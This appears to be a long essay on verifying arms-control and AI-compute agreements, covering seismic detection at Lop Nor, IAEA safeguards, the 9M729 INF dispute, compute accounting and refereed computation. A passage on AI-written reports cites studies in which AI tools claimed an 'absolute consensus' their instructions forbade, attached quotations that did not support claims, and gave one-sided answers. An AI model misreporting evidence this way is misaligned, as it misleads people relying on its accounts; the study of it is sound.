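The United States has continued to press China about the suspected tests in confidential talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 30 September it set off chemical explosives underground to learn how to detect decoupled tests, Singh (2026) reported in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*. By October, Washington wanted each country to let the other visit its nuclear sites, Atwood and Winkie (2026) reported in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*.

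### What a checker could confirm

A certificate about the 2020 event could contain the recordings, signed by the station, and the steps for computing a P/S ratio from them. A checker could verify the signatures, recompute the ratio and compare it with ratios from a list of known earthquakes and explosions. The result would be a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability that an explosion would produce such a signal divided by the probability that an earthquake would.

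Suppose 12 of 20 known explosions had a P/S ratio at least this high, but only 3 of 50 known earthquakes did. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 divided by 0.06, or 10. To get the odds that the event was an explosion, each government multiplies this ratio by the odds it would have given before seeing the signal. Two governments could therefore accept the same certificate and reach different conclusions. One that thought only one in 1,000 such events was an explosion would now put the chance at about 1 per cent, while one that had started from one in ten would put it at 53 per cent.

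The parties might not accept the list of comparison events. If 15 of 50 earthquakes closer to the test site had such high ratios, the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 2. The checker would accept either calculation, because it cannot determine which earthquakes are relevant. Known explosions are also a problem, because they can be much larger than the suspicious event. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for ten Chinese tests at Lop Nor between 1990 and 1996. Even the smallest of these produced waves over 100 times larger than those from a magnitude 2.75 event. The parties could reduce such disputes by agreeing on a rule for choosing comparison events before anything suspicious happens. They could also set off chemical explosions at each other's test sites to obtain suitable recordings.

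A state could also search through many events and present only the one that looks most like an explosion. Kitov reprocessed three days of monitoring data from a wide area around Lop Nor without knowing the time of the alleged test. The automatic search found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June, and their timing suggested that most came from mines and other industry. At ten events a day, a discriminant that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless events would flag about 36 a year. The certificate would therefore have to state how many events the generator had examined.

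Recordings from more stations would help most. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have them, but China's large earthquake network is mostly closed to outsiders. If China released its 2020 recordings now, the United States could suspect that somebody had altered them. If China had published a cryptographic commitment to its data each day, it could now prove that nobody had changed the 22 June files since then, though not that the files were genuine to begin with.

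### Who decides

Under the treaty, the CTBTO supplies data and analysis, but states make the final judgment on whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake. A state that remains suspicious can use the network's data, its own intelligence or both to ask the other state for an explanation or request an on-site inspection. The treaty's 51-member Executive Council must decide on an inspection request within 96 hours. Approval needs 30 votes, so 22 members can block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining.

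A good certificate could help persuade the council, but its members would still have to weigh the seismic evidence against intelligence they might not be allowed to see. A precise location also matters, because an inspection area may cover at most 1,000 square kilometres and extend no more than 50 kilometres in any direction. The CTBTO's two positions for the 2020 event would not both fit inside one. Inspectors could look for radioactive gas, or use gravity and electrical measurements to search for a hidden cavity. After six years the most useful gases would have decayed, but a cavity might remain.

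None of these powers exists yet, because the treaty is not in force, so for now an inspection at Lop Nor would need China's consent. By February 2026, 178 states had ratified the treaty, but it cannot enter into force until nine particular states also ratify it, including China, Russia and the United States. The CTBTO is still preparing for inspections, and its annual report for 2025 announced a large field exercise in Namibia in 2026, the first since 2014 (CTBTO, 2026).

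## Why the absence of secret activity resists proof

Nobody can turn a state's claim that it has no secret enrichment plant into a certificate. Inspectors checking for such a plant may have no event, coordinates or list of candidate sites to start from, whereas seismologists who record a suspicious tremor know roughly where to look.

The statement that a state has no secret enrichment plant would be false if even one existed, and a short set of evidence could show this, such as coordinates, photographs, and a dust sample with enriched uranium that no declared plant could have produced. But if inspectors visit 1,000 buildings and find nothing, their records are the same whether the state has no secret plant or has one in building 1,001. A sound checker given only those records therefore cannot accept the statement.

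### What an unsuccessful search is worth

A search that finds nothing is still evidence. Its value depends on the *prior*, the probability that analysts gave to a hidden site before the search, and on the chance that the search would have found one. If the prior is p, the detection probability is d and there are no false alarms, the probability of a hidden site after an unsuccessful search is

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

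If the prior probability that a state has a hidden site is 10 per cent, then 100 of 1,000 such states would have one. A search that finds a hidden site four times in five would detect 80 of these and miss 20. It would also find nothing in the 900 states without a site, so 20 of the 920 clean results, or about 2 per cent, would be wrong.

| Detection probability | Prior 1% | Prior 10% | Prior 50% |
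|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 8% | 44% |

As with seismic evidence, governments with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same search.

A second search that also finds four sites in five would cut the 2 per cent to 0.4, but only if its chance of finding a site did not depend on whether the first search had missed it. If both searches use the same satellites, both will probably miss a plant in a tunnel.

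### How the evader lowers the detection rate

A state hiding a site can influence the odds that a search will find it, whereas inspectors who draw items at random from a known list set the odds of detection themselves. Suppose satellites find 80 per cent of secret plants built on the surface but only 10 per cent of those in tunnels. A state that knows this will build in a tunnel. If inspectors put the chance of a secret plant at 10 per cent before the search, finding nothing then lowers it only to 9 per cent.

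Past cases give an unreliable estimate of the detection rate, because analysts know only of the secret sites that somebody eventually found. If satellites had detected 10 of 12 known sites, the rate would seem to be 83 per cent, but the true rate would be 50 per cent if another eight sites had never been found.

Hiding has a price, though. A tunnel takes longer to build and needs more workers, any of whom might talk.

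### Iraq and South Africa

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, and confirmed that the declared material was there. They did not know that Iraq was running a secret bomb programme, partly at the same centre. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its weapons programmes and gave inspectors much wider access. A defector described a project to enrich uranium with *calutrons*, machines that separate isotopes with large magnets. In June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks driving away with the equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

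The United States had used calutrons in the 1940s, and most experts considered them obsolete. Intelligence agencies had been looking mainly for centrifuges, so they were less likely to notice this programme than they would have estimated.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them in secret and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme only in March 1993. The IAEA then had to judge whether the country had declared all its highly enriched uranium. Philippe and Mian write in *The TPNW and nuclear disarmament verification* that archival records played a key part in that check. Inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much it could have produced, and compared the result with the declaration. In September 1993 the agency reported finding no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

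South Africa was a favourable case because one plant had made the bomb material, its records had survived, and the government wanted the check to succeed. Philippe and Mian suggest that a disarming state could commit to a written history of its whole programme at the start, keep it sealed, and open it later.

Iraq had also destroyed weapons in secret, in 1991, but kept poor records of what it destroyed. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002, they could not match the chemical and biological weapons Iraq had made with those it could show it had destroyed. They carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months and found no stockpiles. The IAEA told the Security Council on 7 March 2003 that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later. An American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion concluded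 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

The formula helps to explain why the inspections changed so few minds. A government that was 90 per cent sure of hidden weapons, and thought inspectors had an 80 per cent chance of finding them, should have lowered its estimate to 64 per cent when they found none. If it believed Iraq hid things so well that inspectors had only a 10 per cent chance, its estimate would have stayed at 89 per cent. Anyone who attributes every empty building to better concealment has in effect set the detection probability near zero, and can learn almost nothing from such inspections. Before 1991, by contrast, governments were too reassured by inspections that had little chance of finding a secret programme.

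### The Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion

The discovery in Iraq led the IAEA's members to approve a model Additional Protocol in 1997. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021), it is meant to let the agency give assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones. A state that accepts it has to report on activities and sites such as uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can usually visit such places at 24 hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles may show that somebody has enriched uranium there.

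The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 144 states with a protocol in force on 30 June 2025, 138 of which also had a full safeguards agreement. Another 47 states with safeguards agreements had no protocol in force.

The agency's *broader conclusion*, now in place for 75 states, is that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The agency can draw it if it finds no sign that the state has diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates received the conclusion for the fourth year in a row. This lets the agency streamline its routine checks there.

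The step from "no sign of" to "all material remains" is a judgment, and it can be no more reliable than the search behind it. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 field verifications and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images for 191 states in 2025. That is an average of about 15 images per state, so the agency has to choose carefully where to look.

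The IAEA declines to draw a conclusion where there has been no proper search. Thirteen states with little or no nuclear material have old agreements that suspend both their initial report and the agency's right to verify, and the IAEA no longer draws a conclusion for them. It also warned Iran in January 2026 that, without declarations and access, it could not conclude that no nuclear material had been diverted (IAEA, 2026).

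Even a determined search can take decades. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (May 2025) assessed that three undeclared locations were part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

### The dispute over the state-level concept

The IAEA uses its *state-level concept* to decide where to look. The agency plans for each state as a whole instead of applying the same checks to every facility of a given type. Analysts list the *acquisition paths*, the sequences of steps by which the state could obtain material for a bomb, and estimate whether each would take up to two years, two to five years, or five years or more. The agency sets higher detection goals for short paths and for paths that involve sensitive material.

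Inspectors have several chances to detect a secret programme, because it needs several facilities. Suppose a wholly secret programme needs a mine, a plant to convert the uranium to gas, a centrifuge workshop and an enrichment plant, and the agency has an independent 40 per cent chance of noticing each. The chance that all four go unnoticed is $0.6^4$, or about 13 per cent. If the state takes uranium gas from a declared store, it needs only the last two, and the chance that both go unnoticed rises to 36 per cent. The agency could compensate by guarding the store more closely.

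From about 2012, Russia and several other states objected to the concept. They wanted to know who would judge a state, whether intelligence from its rivals would count, and what would prevent the agency from inspecting unpopular governments more heavily. The IAEA published a long clarification in 2014 and has since standardised the analysis. Experts from 13 countries, including Russia, helped define a model secret plant with standard processing times. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the revised method to 45 states with the broader conclusion. The expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them. The IAEA says the method lets it differentiate between states without discrimination.

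Experts can agree on how fast a state could enrich uranium, but no standard procedure can establish how likely its government is to want a bomb. If the agency ignored that likelihood when choosing where to focus, it would spend effort on states that nobody suspects. But if it took suspicion into account, it would have to defend that suspicion to the state concerned.

A related dispute concerns the protocol itself, which states are free to refuse. According to the disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, Brazil opposes making a voluntary measure the standard for safeguards, while South Africa wants every state to adopt the protocol.

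### Replacing an open search with a bounded one

Inspectors can sometimes replace "nothing is hidden anywhere" with a narrower claim that they can check.

One way to check for secret activity is to monitor a *chokepoint*, a step that every violator has to take. Centrifuges, for example, need special materials and parts that few factories can make. If every known factory accounts for what it sells, a secret enrichment plant would need either an unknown supplier or a known one that falsifies its account.

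*Perimeter monitoring* applies the same idea to a single site. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. If a state had at most 50 hidden missiles when such monitoring began, and the factory is its only source, it can have at most 50 later. The inspectors still have to establish that no second factory exists.

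Past production can leave physical traces. In some reactors the fuel sits in blocks of graphite, which contain a little boron. Neutrons gradually destroy one isotope, boron-10, and barely affect the other, boron-11. The fraction of boron-10 that remains is

$$f=e^{-\sigma\Phi},$$

where Φ measures how many neutrons have passed through the graphite and σ how readily boron-10 absorbs them. Plutonium production is roughly proportional to Φ. Suppose a state declares 100 kilograms, which should have left 72 per cent of the boron-10, but samples show only 60 per cent. Production was then about

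$$100 \times \frac{\ln 0.60}{\ln 0.72} \approx 155 \text{ kg},$$

and the declaration leaves out enough for six bombs. For heavily used reactors, analysts can measure other trace elements that neutrons destroy more slowly.

This method works better for small programmes than for large ones. An error of 3 per cent is under 5 kilograms here, but for a country that has made 100 tonnes of plutonium it is 3 tonnes, or 375 significant quantities. The samples also provide no information about a reactor that inspectors have never seen.

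In 1992, samples exposed a false declaration by North Korea. The country had said it separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the IAEA's analysis indicated several operations over a number of years.

### A certificate for a satellite search

An AI model could search a whole country for suspicious buildings, and a certificate could show that it had done so. For a country of 500,000 square kilometres divided into one-kilometre tiles, the checker would confirm four things:

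1. Signed and dated images cover all 500,000 tiles.
2. The model that searched them is the one the searching side committed to beforehand.
3. The model's recorded scores are right. The checker can recompute them for randomly chosen tiles, or verify a zero-knowledge proof that covers them all.
4. Analysts have examined every tile with a score above the agreed threshold. If the model flags one harmless tile in 1,000, there are about 500 to examine.

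The certificate would also state a miss rate. Suppose the model missed 20 of 200 secret plants in a test set, or 10 per cent, and clouds hid 3 per cent of the tiles. A plant at a random location would then have an 87 per cent chance of detection, and a search that found nothing would lower the probability that a secret plant exists from 10 per cent to 1.4 per cent. If a violator has a 50 per cent chance of building underground, where the model cannot detect a plant, the chance of detection falls to 44 per cent and the probability of a secret plant after the same search rises to about 6 per cent. The checker can confirm that the model missed 20 of the 200 test plants, but not that a real violator's plant would resemble them.

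Sharing the model creates a further problem, because a state that has a copy can photograph its own buildings and adjust the camouflage until the score drops below the threshold. The searching side could instead keep the model secret and publish only a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof. The test set should stay secret too, and someone both sides accept would have to confirm that it was fair.

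The searched state could also benefit, because a rival could no longer dismiss a clean result by claiming that half the country had not been examined.

### Limits on AI training

Researchers now apply these ideas to possible agreements on AI. States might agree, for instance, not to train an AI model with more than a set amount of computation, or to declare such training in advance. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider large-scale use, meaning thousands of AI chips for several months, and separate the verification of declared uses from the search for undeclared ones. Each part contains two questions:

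| Question | Possible evidence | What a checker could accept |
|---|---|---|
| Did the declared training produce this model? | Commitments to data and code; re-running parts of the work | A certificate, if the recording hardware is sound |
| Does the declared model have the required properties? | Agreed tests on the committed model | A certificate of the test results |
| Is all use of known data centres accounted for? | Logs, network records, power measurements | An upper limit on unexplained use |
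| Are there hidden chips or data centres? | Chip tracking, informants, intelligence | At most a probability |

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sets out a detailed design for declared data centres. It is a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation. Devices called *network taps* copy the traffic between computers. The host keeps the readable data, and the other state receives only signed hashes of it. Later the other state picks records at random, and the host must enter them into a secure, isolated set of computers, which re-runs the work and releases only an agreed result.

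Random checks are effective here because a large training run leaves many records. If a forbidden run requires 30,000 false records and the other state checks one record in 10,000, it has a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false record. The design also assumes that states want to cheat unnoticed, so a single failed check could expose a violator.

But a mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous signals. He wants the parties to test for typical false alarms and agree on how to investigate them.

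The hardware is another weak point. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated how code that all parties have inspected can run on private data from several of them. The demonstration relied on security features already found in ordinary chips. Harack doubts that those features would withstand a determined great power, and proposes a neutral data centre that both sides oversee.

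The third question in the table calls for *compute accounting*, a tally of how chip-hours are used. Suppose a forbidden run takes 5,000 chips and 100 days, or 12 million chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify how it used 6.9 million of them, 300,000 remain unexplained. At that rate, the centre would need 40 months to accumulate enough for the run, and ten such centres working together would need four. Developers are getting better at spreading training across several sites, so the accounts have to cover all the centres together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chip-hours a violator needs, so the parties would have to revise the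 limit.

None of these methods covers chips that nobody has declared. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. If factories have made a million chips, inspectors have located 960,000 and records show that owners scrapped 25,000, then 15,000 are unaccounted for. Those 15,000 could complete the forbidden run in 33 days. Inspectors cannot tell from the ledger whether they are in a warehouse, in a smuggler's hands or were scrapped without being recorded.

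A chip could also help prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, since no signal travels faster than light. But the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else.

Baker and colleagues therefore include people among their sources of evidence, through whistleblower programmes, interviews and espionage. If a secret project employs 500 people and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent. If the state picks loyal staff who are each a tenth as likely to report it, that chance falls to 22 per cent. Philippe and Mian recall the physicist Joseph Rotblat's proposal that a disarmament treaty should make such reporting a citizen's right and duty.

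Baker and colleagues expect that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three based on people. They think a state could probably get around the technical ones for now. They treat satellite images only as a supplement.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley considers a US-Chinese agreement to declare every training run above a set size and argues that solving one verification problem can make others worse. If the parties restrict inspectors' access to protect their secrets, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access.

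If the prior probability of a secret data centre is 10 per cent, and a search that would detect four in five such sites finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2 per cent. A search with a 95 per cent chance of detection would lower it to 0.6 per cent, but might require access to military bases and every large user of electricity. A government might reasonably accept the 2 per cent chance instead, and its critics could then accuse it of tolerating a secret AI project.

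MIRI's design eases the conflict at declared data centres because confidential data never leave the building. It helps much less with the search for undeclared ones, where governments depend on intelligence they cannot share and on visits to places that may hold unrelated secrets.

The acceptable level of doubt depends on what a violator could gain. Daley assumes that both states value early warning and that neither expects a short lead in AI to last. If a lead of a few months could give one side a permanent advantage, the leading state would have little reason to accept monitoring, and the other could not safely ignore even a 2 per cent chance of a hidden project.

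## Evidence files for questions that need judgment

When no program can decide a treaty question, a generator can still assemble an *evidence bundle*, a structured file that lists claims, arguments and sources separately. People still have to judge the claims, but they can see what each one depends on. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes something similar for AI-written research reports, where every key claim links to specific evidence and contradictions stay visible. The dispute that ended the INF Treaty shows how much people could settle with such a file.

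### The 9M729 dispute

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 2013 the United States told Russia that a new Russian cruise missile, the 9M729, broke this rule. The treaty text, published by the Federation of American Scientists, defines the range of most ballistic missiles as the longest distance flown in a test. It defines the range of most cruise missiles as the distance they could fly before running out of fuel, so short tests alone cannot show that a cruise missile is legal.

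The treaty also let a state test cruise missiles from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to put them on ships or aircraft. In late 2018, Daniel Coats, then head of US intelligence, accused Russia of exploiting this clause (*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*). He said Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then tested the same missile at shorter ranges from a mobile one.

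The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) lists what the United States says it gave Russia, including the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies that built the missile. The flight data stayed secret. Coats complained that Russia kept asking for more information to find out how the United States had detected the violation.

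In January 2019 Russia displayed the 9M729 missile's launcher and canister, along with a diagram. Podvig's *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019) reports Russia's claim that the missile had almost the same engine and fuel tank as an older missile with a range of 490 kilometres, but a larger warhead and a range of only 480. A Russian general added that all surface-to-surface missile tests at the site from 2008 to 2014, except those of intercontinental missiles, had stayed below the treaty limit. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that the United States had already rejected an offer to view the missile because a static display would not verify its range. Podvig wanted the United States to say whether the general was wrong, but did not expect it to. The United States left the treaty that August.

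More evidence came from the war in Ukraine. A Ukrainian official said Russia had fired the missile 23 times since August 2025, according to Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). Ukrainian prosecutors said one flew more than 1,200 kilometres on 5 October. A later Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post describes fragments stamped 9M729. Outside experts thought the fragments were probably genuine, but Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs of them originated.

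### The American charge as an assurance case

Engineers who must show that an aircraft or a railway is safe often write an *assurance case*. *Security Assurance Cases* (2020) quotes a standard definition, "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence". The writer starts with one main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each is small enough to support with evidence.

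Two formats are common. In *claims-arguments-evidence*, each argument explains why smaller claims are enough to establish a larger one. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a version that also records *defeaters*, which are doubts about a claim, an argument or a piece of evidence. *Goal structuring notation* uses a similar tree, with differently shaped boxes for goals, strategies, evidence and assumptions.

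The main American claim, that the 9M729 was a banned missile, divides into three:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Russia's position |
|---|---|---|
| It is a ground-launched cruise missile | Russia showed its mobile launcher | Agreed |
| Russia did not build it only for ships or aircraft | Russia deployed it with ground forces | Agreed |
| It can fly at least 500 km | Long test flights, known from secret US data | Denied |

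Only the last claim was in dispute. It requires both that a missile flew that far from the fixed launcher and that the missile was a 9M729. One defeater is that American analysts may have mistaken a naval missile for a 9M729. Coats himself said that Russia had developed permitted missiles in parallel and tested them from the same site. The public evidence against this defeater was his assertion that the missile was a 9M729.

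A bundle could mark the flight data as withheld and include a cryptographic commitment to them, in case the United States released them later. Until then, a neutral reader would have to decide how far to trust American intelligence.

### Competing explanations and their probabilities

An assurance case is an argument for one conclusion, while analysis of competing hypotheses, a method that Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, compares several. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes its eight steps. Analysts list the possible explanations and the evidence, then mark in a table whether each item of evidence fits each explanation. They drop items that fit every explanation, try to rule explanations out, and test how much the result depends on a few items. Finally, they report their conclusion and say what future events would change it.

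| Evidence | Over 500 km by 2019 | Never over 500 km | Range extended after 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US report of long test flights | Fits | Conflicts | Conflicts |
| Russian statement that all tests were short | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |
| Russia's display in 2019 | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Ukrainian report of a 1,200 km flight in 2025 | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |

The display fits every explanation, so it doesn't help choose between them. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which proposes stricter rules for assurance cases, makes the general point that evidence must both support a claim and distinguish it from the alternatives.

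Counting each explanation's conflicts with the evidence rules out the middle one but leaves the other two tied with one conflict each. The last explanation requires Russia to have extended the missile's range after the treaty ended, which is possible, but it also requires American analysts to have confused two missiles years earlier. The first explanation therefore seems considerably more likely. This is a judgment about plausibility, and it relies on a flight distance reported by Ukraine, which is at war with Russia.

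A *Bayesian network* expresses such judgments as probabilities, using a diagram with an arrow from each fact to whatever depends on it and a table giving the probability of each outcome. Suppose a reader in 2019 gives even odds that the missile could fly more than 500 kilometres. Two American reports describe long flights, and each report is four times as likely if the missile has that range as if it does not. If the reports are independent, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If both rely on the same identification of the missile, the second report may add nothing to the first, and the odds rise only to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. The network shows this dependence as arrows from the shared identification to both reports.

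### What a program can check in a bundle

A checker can confirm a good deal about a bundle without deciding whether its conclusion is right.

| A program can check that | A person has to judge whether |
|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the files since the agreed date | The source was honest and able to know |
| Each source exists and contains the quoted words | The quotation supports the claim |
| The sums and probabilities follow from the inputs | The inputs are reasonable |
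| Every claim has support, and none supports itself | The support is strong enough |
| The table covers every listed explanation | Somebody has left out a better one |

A claim can support itself when governments repeat each other. Seapower's *Russian Missile System Deployments Jeopardize U.S. Commitment to INF Treaty* reports that the United States shared its findings on the 9M729 with its allies. If an ally then said it agreed, and the United States cited this as confirmation, the bundle would contain a loop. A program can find the loop by following the links, but only if the ally's statement names its source.

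### How much proof is enough

People who agree on the evidence can still disagree about whether it proves a violation. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil cases require only proof on the balance of probabilities, meaning the claim is more likely true than not.

Investigators at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Their standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe, which is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. In January 2023 they found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018. An earlier joint investigation with the United Nations graded its evidence as overwhelming, substantial or sufficient.

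The INF Treaty set no standard. Coats said that US policy officials from several agencies ultimately make such findings, and Russia had no reason to accept their threshold. One way to choose a threshold is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. If a false accusation costs *a* and overlooking a real violation costs *m*, accusing is the better choice when the probability of a violation is above

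$$\frac{a}{a+m}.$$

Asking a question in a joint commission does little harm even if the suspicion is wrong. If *a* is a ninth of *m*, a probability above 10 per cent is enough. Leaving a treaty by mistake could do far more harm. If *a* is nine times *m*, the probability must exceed 90 per cent, so the 80 per cent in the example with two linked reports would not be enough. A treaty could therefore set a low standard for questions, a higher one for special inspections and the highest for withdrawal.

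### Trials of structured analysis

Experiments give little support to the idea that competing-hypotheses analysis makes people more accurate. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared intelligence analysts trained in the method with colleagues who used no particular method. The trained group's probabilities were less consistent and slightly less accurate. Correcting the analysts' probabilities to add up properly and then averaging them across analysts worked much better.

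In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty analysts to use the method or not. Those who used it often skipped steps and were less likely to take account of *base rates*, or how common each possibility was to begin with. Dhami and colleagues note that the method can depart from Bayes' theorem when some explanations start out much more likely than others. The table above has this weakness because it treats all three explanations as equally likely at the start.

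Supporters say the method encourages critical thinking and leaves an audit trail, which they consider especially useful on controversial issues. The trials measured the accuracy of probabilities, so they do not show whether an audit trail helps a rival find a mistake. For a treaty, helping a rival find mistakes may be a better reason to use the method than accuracy.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel ignited on a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a *safety case*, an assurance case about safety, which had taken almost four years and over £400,000 to produce. In the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

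The manufacturer had written the safety case, and hardly any of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew it existed. About 40 per cent of the listed risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that caused the crash. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the Nimrod review's explanation that those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) also warns that goal structuring notation can become too complex, and says he has seen charts several yards long. A generator could easily produce far longer ones.

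Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" when properly used. The review recommended keeping them but making them shorter, involving the people who operate the equipment, and renaming them "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. A state that compiles a bundle about its own compliance is in much the same position as the Nimrod's manufacturer. The agreed format should therefore require the state to list the best reasons to doubt its conclusion.

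### How accurate AI-written reports are

Invented sources are the easiest problem to fix. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 3 to 13 per cent of the web addresses cited by ten AI systems had probably never existed. They then gave three models an 83-line program that tests links and let them correct their own answers. The share of links confirmed broken fell below 1 per cent for all three.

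Some AI tools can also quote sources accurately. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern. Two of the tools quoted every passage word for word. But all three judged relevance poorly, treating 40 to 79 per cent of passing mentions as substantial discussions. When the tools summarised where the articles agreed, one reported "absolute consensus", although the instructions forbade claiming a consensus that the sources did not demonstrate.

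*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model's quotations support its claims. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98 per cent of its medical claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37 per cent. In one case the model advised a pregnant patient to take aspirin from the twelfth week, but the quotation recommended aspirin without mentioning a week. A program that only checked the quotation's wording against the source would have passed this claim.

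In the same study, another AI searched the documents that Claude had read and found enough evidence to raise the share of supported claims to 85 per cent, so most of the missing support was available. Asking for a quotation for every point of a claim also improved most models' results. AI systems can catch some of their own overstatements too. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that an earlier paper had studied nearly the same question. The systems' own checks caught 21 of those 26 errors but also rejected 3 of the 12 correct claims.

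One-sidedness is harder to detect, because every statement in a one-sided report can be true. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked AI search and research tools 168 debate questions, often worded to favour one side. The research tools gave only one side in 55 to 95 per cent of their answers. Similarly, a generator asked why the 9M729 broke the treaty might never mention the naval missiles. The parties should therefore agree on neutral wording for the question and require evidence for each listed explanation.

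These tools date from August 2025 and differed widely. The sources listed by OpenAI's GPT-5 research tool failed to support 12.5 per cent of its relevant statements, compared with 97.5 per cent for Perplexity's. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used an AI model to judge support, and its judgments matched those of human judges only moderately well.

Asking a second AI system may add less than it seems to. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) found that reference lists from different models overlapped about twice as much as chance would predict, so two governments' generators could overlook the same source. Telling a generator to attack the other side's bundle would at least direct it to look for what that bundle left out.

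## Opposing AI systems arguing before a shared judge

Two rival states could each use their own AI system instead of relying on one generator's account of the evidence. One system would argue that a declaration complies with the treaty, and the other would argue that it does not. The two would narrow their disagreement to one small point, and a judge that both states had inspected would rule on that point alone. This provably works when the dispute is about a calculation. When it is about what the evidence means, the guarantees need stronger assumptions, and experiments have had mixed results.

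### Finding the disputed step in a calculation

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) shows how someone with a weak computer can hand a calculation to several powerful ones and learn the correct answer as long as at least one of them is honest. This is called *refereed computation*.

Suppose two states run the same agreed program on a plutonium ledger with a million entries. They start from the same opening stock, but one ends with 420 kilograms and the other with 428. The referee, a small program, asks both for their running total after entry 500,000. If the totals match, the referee looks for the disagreement in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. It keeps halving the disputed stretch:

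| Round | Running total after entry | Do the states agree? | Entries still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | Yes | 500,001 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 750,000 | No | 500,001 to 750,000 |
| 3 | 625,000 | Yes | 625,001 to 750,000 |
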